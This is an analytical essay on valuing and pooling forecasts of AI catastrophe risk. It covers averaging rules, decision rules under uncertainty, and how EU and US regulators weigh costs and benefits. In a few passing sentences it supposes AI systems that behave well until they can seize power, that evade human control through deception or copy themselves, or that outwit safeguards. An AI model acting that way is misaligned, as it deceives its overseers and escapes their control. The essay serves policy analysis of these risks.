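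A forecaster who puts the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of advanced AI at 50% therefore puts the risk at 6% if advanced AI is built. When γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, the cutoff is 4.9%, so 3% appears to justify going ahead but 6% doesn't. If the forecaster instead thinks advanced AI is 80% likely, the risk if it is built is 3.75%, which is below the cutoff, so going ahead is better.

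For spending, which figure to use depends on when the government has to commit the money. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, so his model needs the higher, conditional figure. A government that sets its safety budget before it knows whether advanced AI will be developed should use the overall figure, because the money will achieve nothing if advanced AI never arrives.

A low overall figure can come from doubt about AI's abilities rather than confidence in its safety. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) argues that AI systems are far from being able to keep improving themselves without people. Klainerman, a mathematician, expects fundamental changes in their design to remain human work for the foreseeable future. Someone who agrees could put the probability of catastrophe near zero and still think that a superintelligence would be deadly.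 That person's low estimate would not be a reason to let companies build a superintelligence if it turned out that they could.

In the follow-up survey, the tournament's organisers asked directly for conditional estimates, using two definitions of advanced AI. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, and transformative AI as AI accompanied by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. For each, Hadshar gives the median estimate of the probability of extinction if it arrives by 2070.

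| Assumption and period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

Jones's example is an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, which is closer to the second definition. The experts' figures for 2100 are 3% for transformative AI, which is below his 4.9% cutoff, and 6% for AGI, which is above it. But the cutoff is for the total risk of adopting AI, so the figures for 2200 fit it better. The experts' figure for 2200 is 5%, just above the cutoff. The superforecasters' is 3%, which still justifies going ahead when γ is 2 but not when γ is 3, because the cutoff is then 1.9%. A risk of 0.38% would have been below both cutoffs.

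Assuming AGI and extending the period seem to bring the two groups' forecasts much closer. Among the people who answered the follow-up survey, the experts' original median was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070 and forecast to 2200, the experts' median was little more than twice as high. However, the follow-up question asked about human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it. The superforecasters' median answer was 1%, the same as their tournament median for extinction from all causes by 2100. If they took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have changed their forecasts.

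### Risk before and after safety work

Forecasters should allow for what people will do about a danger. Some participants in the tournament gave low estimates partly because they expected research on AI safety to grow, governments to regulate AI successfully, and people to keep it away from critical systems. This is good forecasting, but it makes their estimates too low to use as a baseline risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, forecasters might still think an impact unlikely because they expected a mission to deflect it. A government would be wrong to cancel the mission because of that forecast, since the forecast assumed the mission would go ahead.

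Jones's model shows how large the error could be for AI. At a baseline risk of 1%, the recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP a year reduces the risk to 0.67%. A forecaster who expected governments to follow this advice would correctly answer 0.67%. But an analyst who entered 0.67% as the baseline would recommend only about 11.5% of GDP, and if governments spent that amount instead, the forecast would be too low.

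This correction is too small to raise the superforecasters' estimate to the researchers'. In Jones's main case, safety spending can remove at most half of the risk, so a forecast of 0.38% that allows for such spending implies a baseline of at most 0.76%. For the baseline to be 5%, the superforecasters would have to expect safety work to remove 92% of the risk.

A more basic objection is that AI has no well-defined case without mitigation. In climate policy, analysts can estimate what a country would emit if nobody tried to limit emissions, because factories and power stations work without any climate measures. An AI company can't sell a system that ignores instructions, so it works on control and reliability even if it cares nothing about extinction. It may be impossible for AI to become very powerful without anyone making it more controllable, and it is hard to see how anyone could sensibly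 estimate the probability of catastrophe in that case.

That is a good objection to taking Jones's zero-spending baseline literally, but it doesn't rule out comparing two possible policies, such as present practice with and without an extra $100 billion a year for safety. Also, commercial pressure mainly leads companies to fix faults that customers notice. Customers would be satisfied with a system that behaved well until it could seize power, so there could still be a large risk for public spending to reduce.

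In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated risks first assuming that companies and governments would continue existing practices, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI, and from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities. If the same proportions held for extinction, mistaking a forecast that assumes these efforts for one that doesn't would roughly halve p.

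The levels themselves can't serve as extinction probabilities, because catastrophic harm in the study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers kept their description of the extra efforts short because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. An analyst who wanted to value a particular programme would have to describe it to the experts.

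### What the corrections leave

Differences in definition can't explain the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. Both groups forecast the same event by the same date, and the experts' median was still eight times as high. The sceptical and worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project also used one definition, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

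Converting two century-long estimates to a single decade barely changes the ratio between them, but it can end a disagreement about policy. If the danger is constant and all ten years of spending are counted, century-long estimates of 0.38% and 5% both imply spending nothing. But the conversion widens the gap with people who expect the danger soon. Hubinger's 10% is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for the period to 2100, and about 200 times their risk for one decade if that risk is constant. Much of that disagreement is about when dangerous AI will arrive, and the next few years should provide evidence on that.

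The gap between superforecasters and researchers shrinks most if half of the researchers' 5% covers futures that people survive and the superforecasters' figure already assumes that safety work will halve the risk. The adjusted estimates are then 2.5% for researchers and 0.76% for superforecasters, a factor of about three instead of 13. The $1,000 safety programme in the opening example would be worth $2,500 per person at the researchers' estimate and $760 at the superforecasters', so the two groups would still disagree about whether to fund it.

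## Whether divergent estimates can be averaged

The standard rules for pooling the superforecasters' 0.38%, the researchers' 5% and the pessimists' 50% give results from 4.6% to 18.5%. An analyst who combines the three estimates because they can't decide between them therefore still has to choose a rule. The table shows the result of each rule and the share of GDP that each version of Jones's condition implies spending on safety each year, if that result were the risk over the next ten years.

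| Pooling rule | Result | Jones's condition | All ten years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.5% | 45% of GDP | 22% of GDP |
| Median | 5% | 33% | 8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.5% | 34% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 4.6% | 32% | 7% |

The mean is the sum of the three probabilities divided by three, and the median is the middle one. The geometric mean of probabilities is the cube root of their product. The geometric mean of odds is the cube root of the product of the odds, p/(1 − p), which here are about 0.0038, 0.053 and 1. The result is 0.059, or a probability of 5.5%.

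The geometric mean of probabilities has a serious defect. It gives a 4.6% chance of catastrophe and a 77.9% chance of no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%. Scaling both up by the same factor until they do gives a 5.5% chance of catastrophe, the same as the geometric mean of odds.

The median and the geometric mean of odds agree here only by coincidence. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundred times lower, the median would still be 5% and the mean would barely move, from 18.5% to 18.3%. But the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.2%, which is too low to justify any spending when all ten years count as a cost. If the pessimists had said 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 31.8% and the geometric mean of odds to 10.9%. The median's stability is useful in a large survey, where some people misread the question or exaggerate, but with only three figures, using it means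 disregarding two of them.

### Why an expected loss calls for the mean

Suppose a minister believes that one of the three groups is right but has no idea which. The $1,000 safety programme in the opening example is then equally likely to be worth $380, $5,000 or $50,000 per person, an average of about $18,500. A single probability of 18.5% gives the same value, because expected loss is proportional to probability. A minister who used 5.5% instead would reject an equally effective programme costing $10,000 per person, although by the minister's own beliefs it would be worth nearly twice that.

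The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log odds) is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, and the post also shows that this can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. An analyst could scale each result up to a third, but then the probability of one event would depend on whether the experts were also asked about the other two.

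One reader of the post gave the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another reader described a case with the same numbers in which the mean does better. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine assume the sequence is random, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every variant of the Covid virus. One can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

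For AI, the mean depends mostly on how much weight the highest estimate gets. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is either 0.38% or 50% should fund the $1,000 programme if they see more than about a 1.2% chance that the higher figure is right. Most people who trust superforecasters would probably accept that there is at least that much chance. But whether the higher figure deserves a weight of 1% or 0.1% is nearly as hard to judge as the probability of catastrophe, and someone who doubts that anyone can estimate that probability will have the same doubt about the weight.

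### Why forecasters often average the odds

The geometric mean of odds has been more accurate than the mean or the median on questions whose answers are now known. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues found this when they combined about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the averaging method, and lowered even the mean's score to 0.122.

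This evidence comes from questions that resolved fairly soon, and the Metaculus forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%. In an older experiment using trivia questions, with answers between 5% and 95%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. Nobody has tested the rules on events as rare and disputed as extinction, where the choice between them matters most.

A reader replied to the post with a simulation that suggests why averaging odds might work. In it, several experts watch the same events unfold, but each stops at a different, unknown time. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that gives extreme answers more influence does better. The post's author accepted this as a good argument for averaging odds. It is less clear that an extreme answer about AI reflects more knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, a forecaster who put the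 risk of extinction at 1 in 100 billion had not seen more of what will happen than one who put it at 1%.

Supporters also point out that with the geometric mean of odds, it doesn't matter whether the analyst averages the estimates before or after applying Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose an AI system does something alarming, and all three groups agree that this is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each group should then double its odds, which raises the three probabilities to 0.76%, 9.5% and 66.7%. Their geometric mean of odds is 10.5%, the same as doubling the odds of the original 5.5%. With the arithmetic mean, the order does matter, since the new probabilities average 25.6%, but doubling the odds of the original 18.5% gives 31.2%.

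The discrepancy disappears if the analyst also revises the weights. The pessimists thought an alarming event more likely than the others did, so its occurrence is some evidence that they are right. Bayes' rule raises their weight from 33% to 42%, and the weighted mean of the new probabilities is then 31.2%. The mean is therefore also consistent, as long as the analyst keeps track of who predicted what.

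Some forecasters also push the combined odds further from even, which they call extremising, because people who each know something different should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 did well on 100 recent Metaculus questions, while a power of 2.5 did slightly worse than no adjustment on the larger set. For AI, a power of 1.5 would lower the estimate from 5.5% to 1.4%. This adjustment makes sense only if the three groups have separate evidence that the risk is low, and the pessimists think the evidence shows the opposite.

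Much of the disagreement between the two sides arises because they use "average" for two different tasks. If several people have each seen part of the evidence, an analyst who wants a good forecast has to guess what they would believe if they shared it, and taking the geometric mean of their odds may be a reasonable shortcut. If the analyst has already learned what they can from others and still thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the right figure for a decision is the arithmetic mean, 25%. An analyst who used the geometric mean of the odds instead would get 9% and turn down a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

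### Low-risk worlds and the average risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to a prize contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, shows how much this distinction can matter. Its best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if someone builds AGI, is 1.6%. The fund's central estimate was 15%, and it had given 3% as an example of an answer that would make it change direction.

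The essay uses Carlsmith's list of steps to catastrophe and a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23%. The essay instead treats the answers to each step as a range of possibilities, draws one for each step, multiplies them and repeats this many times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed this method to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. About a third of the simulated risks were below 1%, more than half were below 3%, and only 7.6% were above 35%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across the simulations.

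A simpler example shows why low risks are so common. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. In half of the eight possible combinations, at least two steps have the low probability, and the overall risk is below 1%. In one combination, all three have the high probability, and the risk is 73%. The mean over all eight is 12.5%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from that one combination.

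The essay argues that the mean is misleading because we probably live in one of the low-risk worlds. Even if that is true, an expected loss should be calculated from the mean of the simulated risks, which is 9.65%, rather than from 1.6%. If either figure were the risk for the next ten years, and all ten years were counted, recommended spending in Jones's model would be zero at 1.6% and about 15% of GDP a year at 9.65%.

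Critics of the essay illustrated the point with urns. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could mean that about 10% of the balls in every urn are dangerous, or that one urn in ten contains almost only dangerous balls and the other nine contain hardly any. Someone who must draw once from an unknown urn should pay the same amount to avoid the danger in either case. The distribution matters if the person can find out which urn it is, or if a safety measure works only on some urns. The essay's practical advice, to learn whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, doesn't depend on replacing the mean.

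The method also depends on whether people who are pessimistic about one step are pessimistic about the others. In the three-step example, suppose the three probabilities are always either all high or all low. Half the cases still have a risk below 1%, but the mean rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Drawing each step's probability separately removes this correlation and makes the average risk too low.

Even the essay doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible. It compares the figure to a doctor's warning of a 1.6% chance of death from donating bone marrow to a stranger, and says that most measures against AI risk that were worth their cost before would still be worth it. The $1,000 programme would be worth $1,600 per person.

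### Averaging the recommendations instead

The 8.1% of GDP from Jones's simulations is an average of the best budget for each of millions of random draws. But a government has to set one budget before it knows which draw is correct.

In Jones's model, welfare at any given level of spending falls in proportion to the baseline risk, so if only that risk is uncertain, the best budget depends only on its mean. A risk that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2% therefore justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year under his original condition, the same as a certain risk of 1%. Averaging the best budgets for each risk in that range gives only about 13.7%.

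The difference is larger for the three published estimates. Under Jones's condition, a government should spend 5.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.38%, 32.6% if it is 5%, and 54.5% if it is 50%. These recommendations average 31%, but a government that gives the three estimates equal weight should spend 45%. With all ten years counted, the recommendations average 14%, and the government should spend 22%. Averaging the recommendations gives too little because spending too little when the risk is 50% does far more harm than spending too much when it is 0.38%.

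Like the baseline risk, the removable share and the value of life multiply the benefit, so their means are enough if they vary independently. The mean isn't enough for the effectiveness of each dollar, because the first dollars are valuable in some draws and nearly useless in others. A rough calculation with Jones's ranges and a fixed ten-year period puts the best single budget at about 12% of GDP under his condition, compared with an average of 8.1% across his simulations. So even before correcting the count of years, the 8.1% average isn't the best budget for a government to choose.

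### What goes into the average

Every rule depends on which estimates an analyst includes. Adding just one more published figure to the original three can change the result substantially.

| Estimates included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, 5%, 50% | 18.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| The same, plus the tournament's AI experts (3%) | 14.6% | 4% | 4.8% |
| The same three, plus the 2026 safety summit (25%) | 20.1% | 15% | 8.3% |

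Giving equal weight to every person instead of every group doesn't solve the problem. The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 would outnumber the 88 superforecasters by 15 to 1, only because AI Impacts could send its survey to thousands of people. An analyst could also give more weight to people who forecast AI progress well. On the Mathematical Olympiad result, the tournament's experts did nearly four times as well as its superforecasters. Weighting the two groups by that ratio gives a mean of about 2.4%, compared with 1.7% with equal weights. But this assumes that people who foresaw the progress are also better judges of the danger, an assumption the tournament's results don't support.

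Averaging also requires an assumption about how much evidence the estimates share. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both end at 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should end at 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. If the experts had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the combined estimate would be 50%. If both had reached 25% by reading the same report, the combined estimate would be 25%. The published estimates of AI risk are closer to the last case, because the people who made them have read many of the same arguments.

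Converting the estimates to a single decade makes the choice of averaging rule more important. If the risk is constant over time, the superforecasters' and researchers' figures become 0.05% and 0.51%, while Hubinger's stays at 10% because it already covers a decade. The mean of these three figures is 3.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.65%. With all ten years counted, Jones's model would recommend spending about 4% of GDP a year at the mean and nothing at the geometric mean.

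A less obvious mistake is to average the probability of catastrophe separately from the effectiveness of safety measures. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 0.4% and thinks the $1,000 programme would remove 1% of it. A pessimist puts the risk at 50% but doubts present methods and expects the programme to remove only 0.01% of it. The programme is worth $400 per person to the optimist and $500 to the pessimist, so both would reject it. An analyst who averaged the two estimates separately would get a risk of 25.2%, of which the programme would remove about 0.5%. The analyst would then value the programme at about $12,700 per person and fund it.

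The programme is worth $50,000 if the pessimist is right about the danger and the optimist is right about the programme, so the analyst's answer isn't necessarily wrong. Averaging the inputs separately treats this combination as no less likely than the others. That is reasonable if the two judgements are unrelated, but not if both follow from one view of AI. Someone who expects a superintelligence to outwit any safeguard will consider it both more dangerous and harder to make safe. When judgements are linked in this way, an analyst should average the reductions in risk that each person expects from a particular policy. The same pessimist might expect a ban on superintelligence to remove most of the danger, so her views could justify a ban but not the programme.

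Economists call agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs or tastes "spurious unanimity", and they disagree about when a government should respect it. *Robust Social Decisions* proposes that a government should defer to people's shared preferences only when those preferences hold across all the probabilities each person considers possible. If the optimist admits that the risk might be 2%, the programme could be worth $2,000 to him, and his vote against it no longer counts as firm.

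### Whether disagreement should change anyone's mind

Philosophers have long debated how much people should change their views when they learn that an equally capable and well-informed person disagrees. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to trust their own arithmetic more, so both should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly has argued against always settling on the midpoint. If one person has weighed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first person's reasons are still good despite the disagreement.

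For AI, it isn't even clear which average to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. To adopt it, the worried group would have to halve its estimate and the sceptics would have to raise theirs more than eightyfold. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, and each group would have to change its odds by the same factor, about 14. Both methods seem fair by some standard, but the $1,000 programme is worth $10,000 per person using the arithmetic mean and $1,700 using the geometric mean.

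Friends who split a bill disagree only about the total and can check their past arithmetic, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about whether intelligence brings power, how quickly AI will improve, and who counts as an expert. Adam Elga, who defends giving an equal's opinion equal weight, points out that each side in such a dispute has reasons to deny that the other is its equal, because the other seems wrong about so many related questions. This explains why neither group in the Institute's project changed its estimate much, but it doesn't show that either was right not to. A government has less excuse to take sides, since it usually has no view on those related questions.

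### Rules that do without an average

*Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* criticises economists for generally assuming that a government knows enough to find the best policy. Several decision rules drop that assumption, so they can be used without assigning weights to the estimates of 0.38%, 5% and 50%.

Maximin expected utility is the worst-case rule that Lashkari mentioned, which for safety spending means acting as if the risk were 50%. Minimax regret, a less extreme rule, compares what a government would lose by wrongly funding a programme with what it would lose by wrongly rejecting it. Suppose a programme removes a hundredth of the risk but costs $30,000 per person. Funding it would waste about $29,600 if the risk is 0.38%, while rejecting it would forgo a net gain of $20,000 if the risk is 50%. Minimax regret therefore recommends rejecting the programme, while maximin recommends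 funding it. For a yes-or-no choice like this, minimax regret is equivalent to assuming a risk of 25.2%, halfway between the highest and lowest estimates. Neither rule depends on how many people hold the views in between, so one extreme estimate can decide the policy.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) uses experts' disagreement about AI as its opening example of a government that fears all its advisers may be wrong. In the model, the government imagines an opponent who chooses the true probabilities to make its policy turn out badly. The opponent incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between those probabilities and the nearest belief the government finds plausible. A small penalty represents a government that trusts nobody's estimate. As the penalty becomes very large, the opponent must stay within the plausible beliefs, and the government's decision rule becomes maximin.

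Mudekereza proves that, under certain conditions, such a government always adopts one person's belief instead of mixing its advisers' beliefs. Part of the reason is that the model treats a mixture as an artificial construct with less support than any of the beliefs it combines. The 18.5% fits that description, since none of the three groups gave it. But if a minister thinks each group has a one-in-three chance of being right, 18.5% describes the minister's own uncertainty rather than a fourth theory of AI.

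In the model, the government picks the one belief under which its best policy achieves the most welfare, a rule that is also hard to accept for AI. Every realistic policy does better if catastrophe is unlikely, so the rule would seem to select the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is strange for a rule meant to be cautious. The version revised in February 2026, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, presents the result more carefully, as one that follows from several requirements together, so a government could avoid it by giving up one of them.

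Mixing becomes possible again if people's interests differ enough and their ranges of plausible beliefs overlap. A superforecaster who accepts anything from 0.1% to 3% and a researcher who accepts anything from 1% to 20% overlap between 1% and 3%, and the $1,000 programme at least breaks even throughout that range. A pessimist who is sure that the risk is above 40% has no overlap with either of them. In Mudekereza's model, the government must then ignore either the pessimist or the other two, in their interests as well as their opinions, but few governments would accept ignoring a citizen's welfare because of her views on AI.

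## How government impact assessments treat the risk

The European Commission assessed its proposed AI Act in 2021, and the US Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for advanced AI in 2024. Neither used a probability of catastrophe to justify its proposal. Officials don't always need one, because they can calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. For a cheap rule, the required reduction is so small that the rule can be justified whether the assumed probability of catastrophe is 0.38%, 5% or 50%. The assumed probability matters when a rule is expensive, or when a government values lives lost in an extinction at much less than $10 million each.

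### Plus signs in Brussels

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five ways of regulating AI, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. It lists six problems, starting with danger to people's safety. The examples include a medical device that misdiagnoses patients unlike those in its training data, a self-driving car that mishandles an unexpected road situation, and a factory robot that injures someone while maximizing its speed. The Commission also considers deliberate attacks, such as stickers that cause a car to misread a stop sign as a speed sign.

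The Commission describes these dangers qualitatively and admits that the risk to fundamental rights is hard to quantify. It gives more figures for the economic effects. For instance, supervision would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state, and a European Parliament study projected that a common ethical framework for AI would add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030.

The Commission rates each policy option from zero to three plus signs. Rules for all AI do best on safety and rights, but they would burden many harmless systems. The Commission concludes that binding rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes for the rest, might protect rights best overall. It counts a use as high-risk if the combined likelihood and severity of harm are high enough, so the method depends on probabilities even though the ratings contain none. An extra plus sign for safety could mean fewer injured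 factory workers or a slightly lower chance of extinction, which would justify very different costs.

The Commission had reasons not to discuss extinction. It based the proposal mainly on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market and was writing about products and services such as recruitment software and medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states added the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in later negotiations, so the 2021 comparison couldn't cover them. Including a probability of catastrophe might not have changed the ranking, because even a high probability favours one option over another only if they reduce the risk by different amounts.

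### A reporting rule for the largest models

The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), dealt with dangers much closer to those in the extinction debate. It would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their security and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. The proposal also listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one that makes a model dangerous.

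The department gave no probability for any of these dangers and put no money value on preventing them. It estimated only the burden on companies, at 5,000 hours a year in total, and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 of them. Even at $200 an hour, that is only $1 million a year. (Companies would also have borne some risk of leaks, since the department itself called the information extremely sensitive.)

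Much of the department's argument is about whether the armed forces and their suppliers could rely on advanced AI, because the department was acting under the Defense Production Act. That act lets the government collect information about industries that support national defence. Leaving out the probability of catastrophe did little harm because the proposed rule would have cost so little. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

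### Official guidance on costs and benefits

US regulatory agencies usually follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to weighing a regulation's costs and benefits. The 2003 version tells agencies to put money values on effects where they can and to describe the others. If a rule's effects reach $1 billion a year, they must also formally analyze the uncertainties, which normally means assigning probabilities to the main unknowns. An agency that proposed a costly AI safety rule would therefore have to give some estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or explain why it couldn't.

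The Biden administration replaced this text in November 2023 with one that gave greater weight to the benefits of regulation, according to E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. Trump (2025) told the budget office in *Executive Order 14192* to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called this "the right thing to do". In April the budget director's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also brought back the 1992 version of the companion guide, which covers federal programmes.

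These changes make it harder to justify preventing a distant catastrophe, because the older texts discount the future more heavily. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 used a standard rate of 2% a year, whereas the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. Preventing $1 trillion of harm 30 years from now is worth about $550 billion today at 2%, but only about $130 billion at 7%. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify the same rule is therefore about four times as high at 7% as at 2%. The 1992 guide for programmes also uses 7%. For a catastrophe ten years away, discounting at that rate raises the break-even probability for the $1,000 safety programme in the opening example from 1% to about 2%.

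Trump's order also limits new regulations regardless of their benefits. An agency that issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings have to offset the new rule's costs. An agency that wanted to impose a $1 billion AI safety rule would have to find $1 billion of savings elsewhere, whether it put the probability of catastrophe at 0.38% or 50%. However, the order exempts rules on national security, so it might not apply to a rule like the Commerce Department's proposal.

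Britain's equivalent guide, the Treasury's Green Book, recommends that officials set out important effects they can't value in money alongside those they can. It also recommends calculating a "switching value", which is how far an uncertain input would have to change before the recommendation changed. Circular A-4 recommends much the same method, called break-even analysis, for rules whose main benefits nobody can quantify.

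### What a $1 billion rule would have to achieve

The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for counter-terrorism rules, such as the one on airport body scanners, because it could not reliably estimate the probability of an attack. Suppose a screening rule costs $100 million a year and a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every ten years. Officials who know how often terrorists have attempted such attacks can judge whether that is plausible.

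The same method works for an AI rule that costs $1 billion a year. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the value of a life are about half as high. For 450 million Europeans, the break-even reduction would be about 1 in 2.3 million.

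An analyst still needs some idea of the existing risk to judge whether an AI rule could achieve such a reduction. The table shows the share of the risk that US rules of different costs would have to remove, if the risk is the same every year. US GDP is about $29 trillion.

| Probability of extinction | Yearly risk | Rule costing $1 billion a year | Rule costing 0.1% of GDP | Rule costing 1% of GDP |
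|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.6% | 17% | Impossible |
| 5% over a century | 1 in 2,000 | 0.06% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 50% over a century | 1 in 145 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The dispute over p hardly matters for the $1 billion rule. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should support the rule if it would remove at least 0.6% of the risk. Probability alone would justify rejecting the rule only if the risk of extinction over a century were below about 0.003%, because then even a rule that removed the entire risk would cost more than it was worth.

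The dispute does matter for a rule that slowed AI enough to reduce GDP by 1%. At the researchers' 5%, such a rule would have to remove a sixth of the risk to break even, which supporters of strict regulation might think achievable. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even removing all of the risk would not be enough. A proposal's direct costs can therefore be misleading. A licensing scheme might cost companies $1 billion a year in paperwork and staff, but if it also delayed useful products, its full cost could belong in one of the right-hand columns.

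Break-even analysis also can't show that a rule reduces the risk. A change of 1 in 3.4 million in the yearly chance of extinction is too small to observe, and an opponent can claim that the rule would increase the risk by the same amount. For instance, other countries might respond by taking more risks, as Chevalier warns. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly risk by 1 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only 1 in 5 million, which isn't enough to break even.

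The method also cannot set a budget. An analyst who considered rules one at a time could approve a thousand that each cost $1 billion a year, for a total of $1 trillion a year. At the superforecasters' estimate, the whole risk is about 166 times the reduction that one such rule must achieve to break even, so no more than 166 of them could break even together. In practice the number would be much smaller, because the first few rules would probably address the dangers that are easiest to remove.

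Break-even analysis can't give officials the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor demand before the state restricts anyone, but it can show what a sceptic would have to believe to oppose a rule. To oppose a cheap measure, the sceptic would have to believe either that the danger is thousands of times smaller than most AI researchers think, or that the measure would barely reduce it.

### The case for spending more by ordinary standards

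Shulman and Thornley argue that if governments applied their usual cost-benefit methods to global catastrophes, they would spend far more on preventing them. They reject basing policy instead on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Some longtermists argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. For example, it might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation.

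Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. It needs probabilities, and Shulman and Thornley take theirs mainly from published estimates. They use Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next century. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

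"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimates that a $400 billion package to reduce catastrophic risk would produce $646 billion in benefits on cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of only 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life instead of $7 million, and a discount rate of 3% instead of 7%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Even on the cautious assumptions, about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting anyone born later.

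AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this calculation but very little of the cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for research on AI safety and governance. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they defend that spending separately. One estimate put the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. That argument relies on the observed frequency of pandemics as bad as Covid, about one per century, and doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented.

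Their overall conclusion therefore still holds with a much lower estimate of AI risk. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of Ord's 10% lowers the combined risk of catastrophe from 1.85% to about 0.85% per decade. The package would then have to remove 12% of the total risk, rather than 5%, to cut it by the same 0.1 percentage points, which is harder but not absurd.

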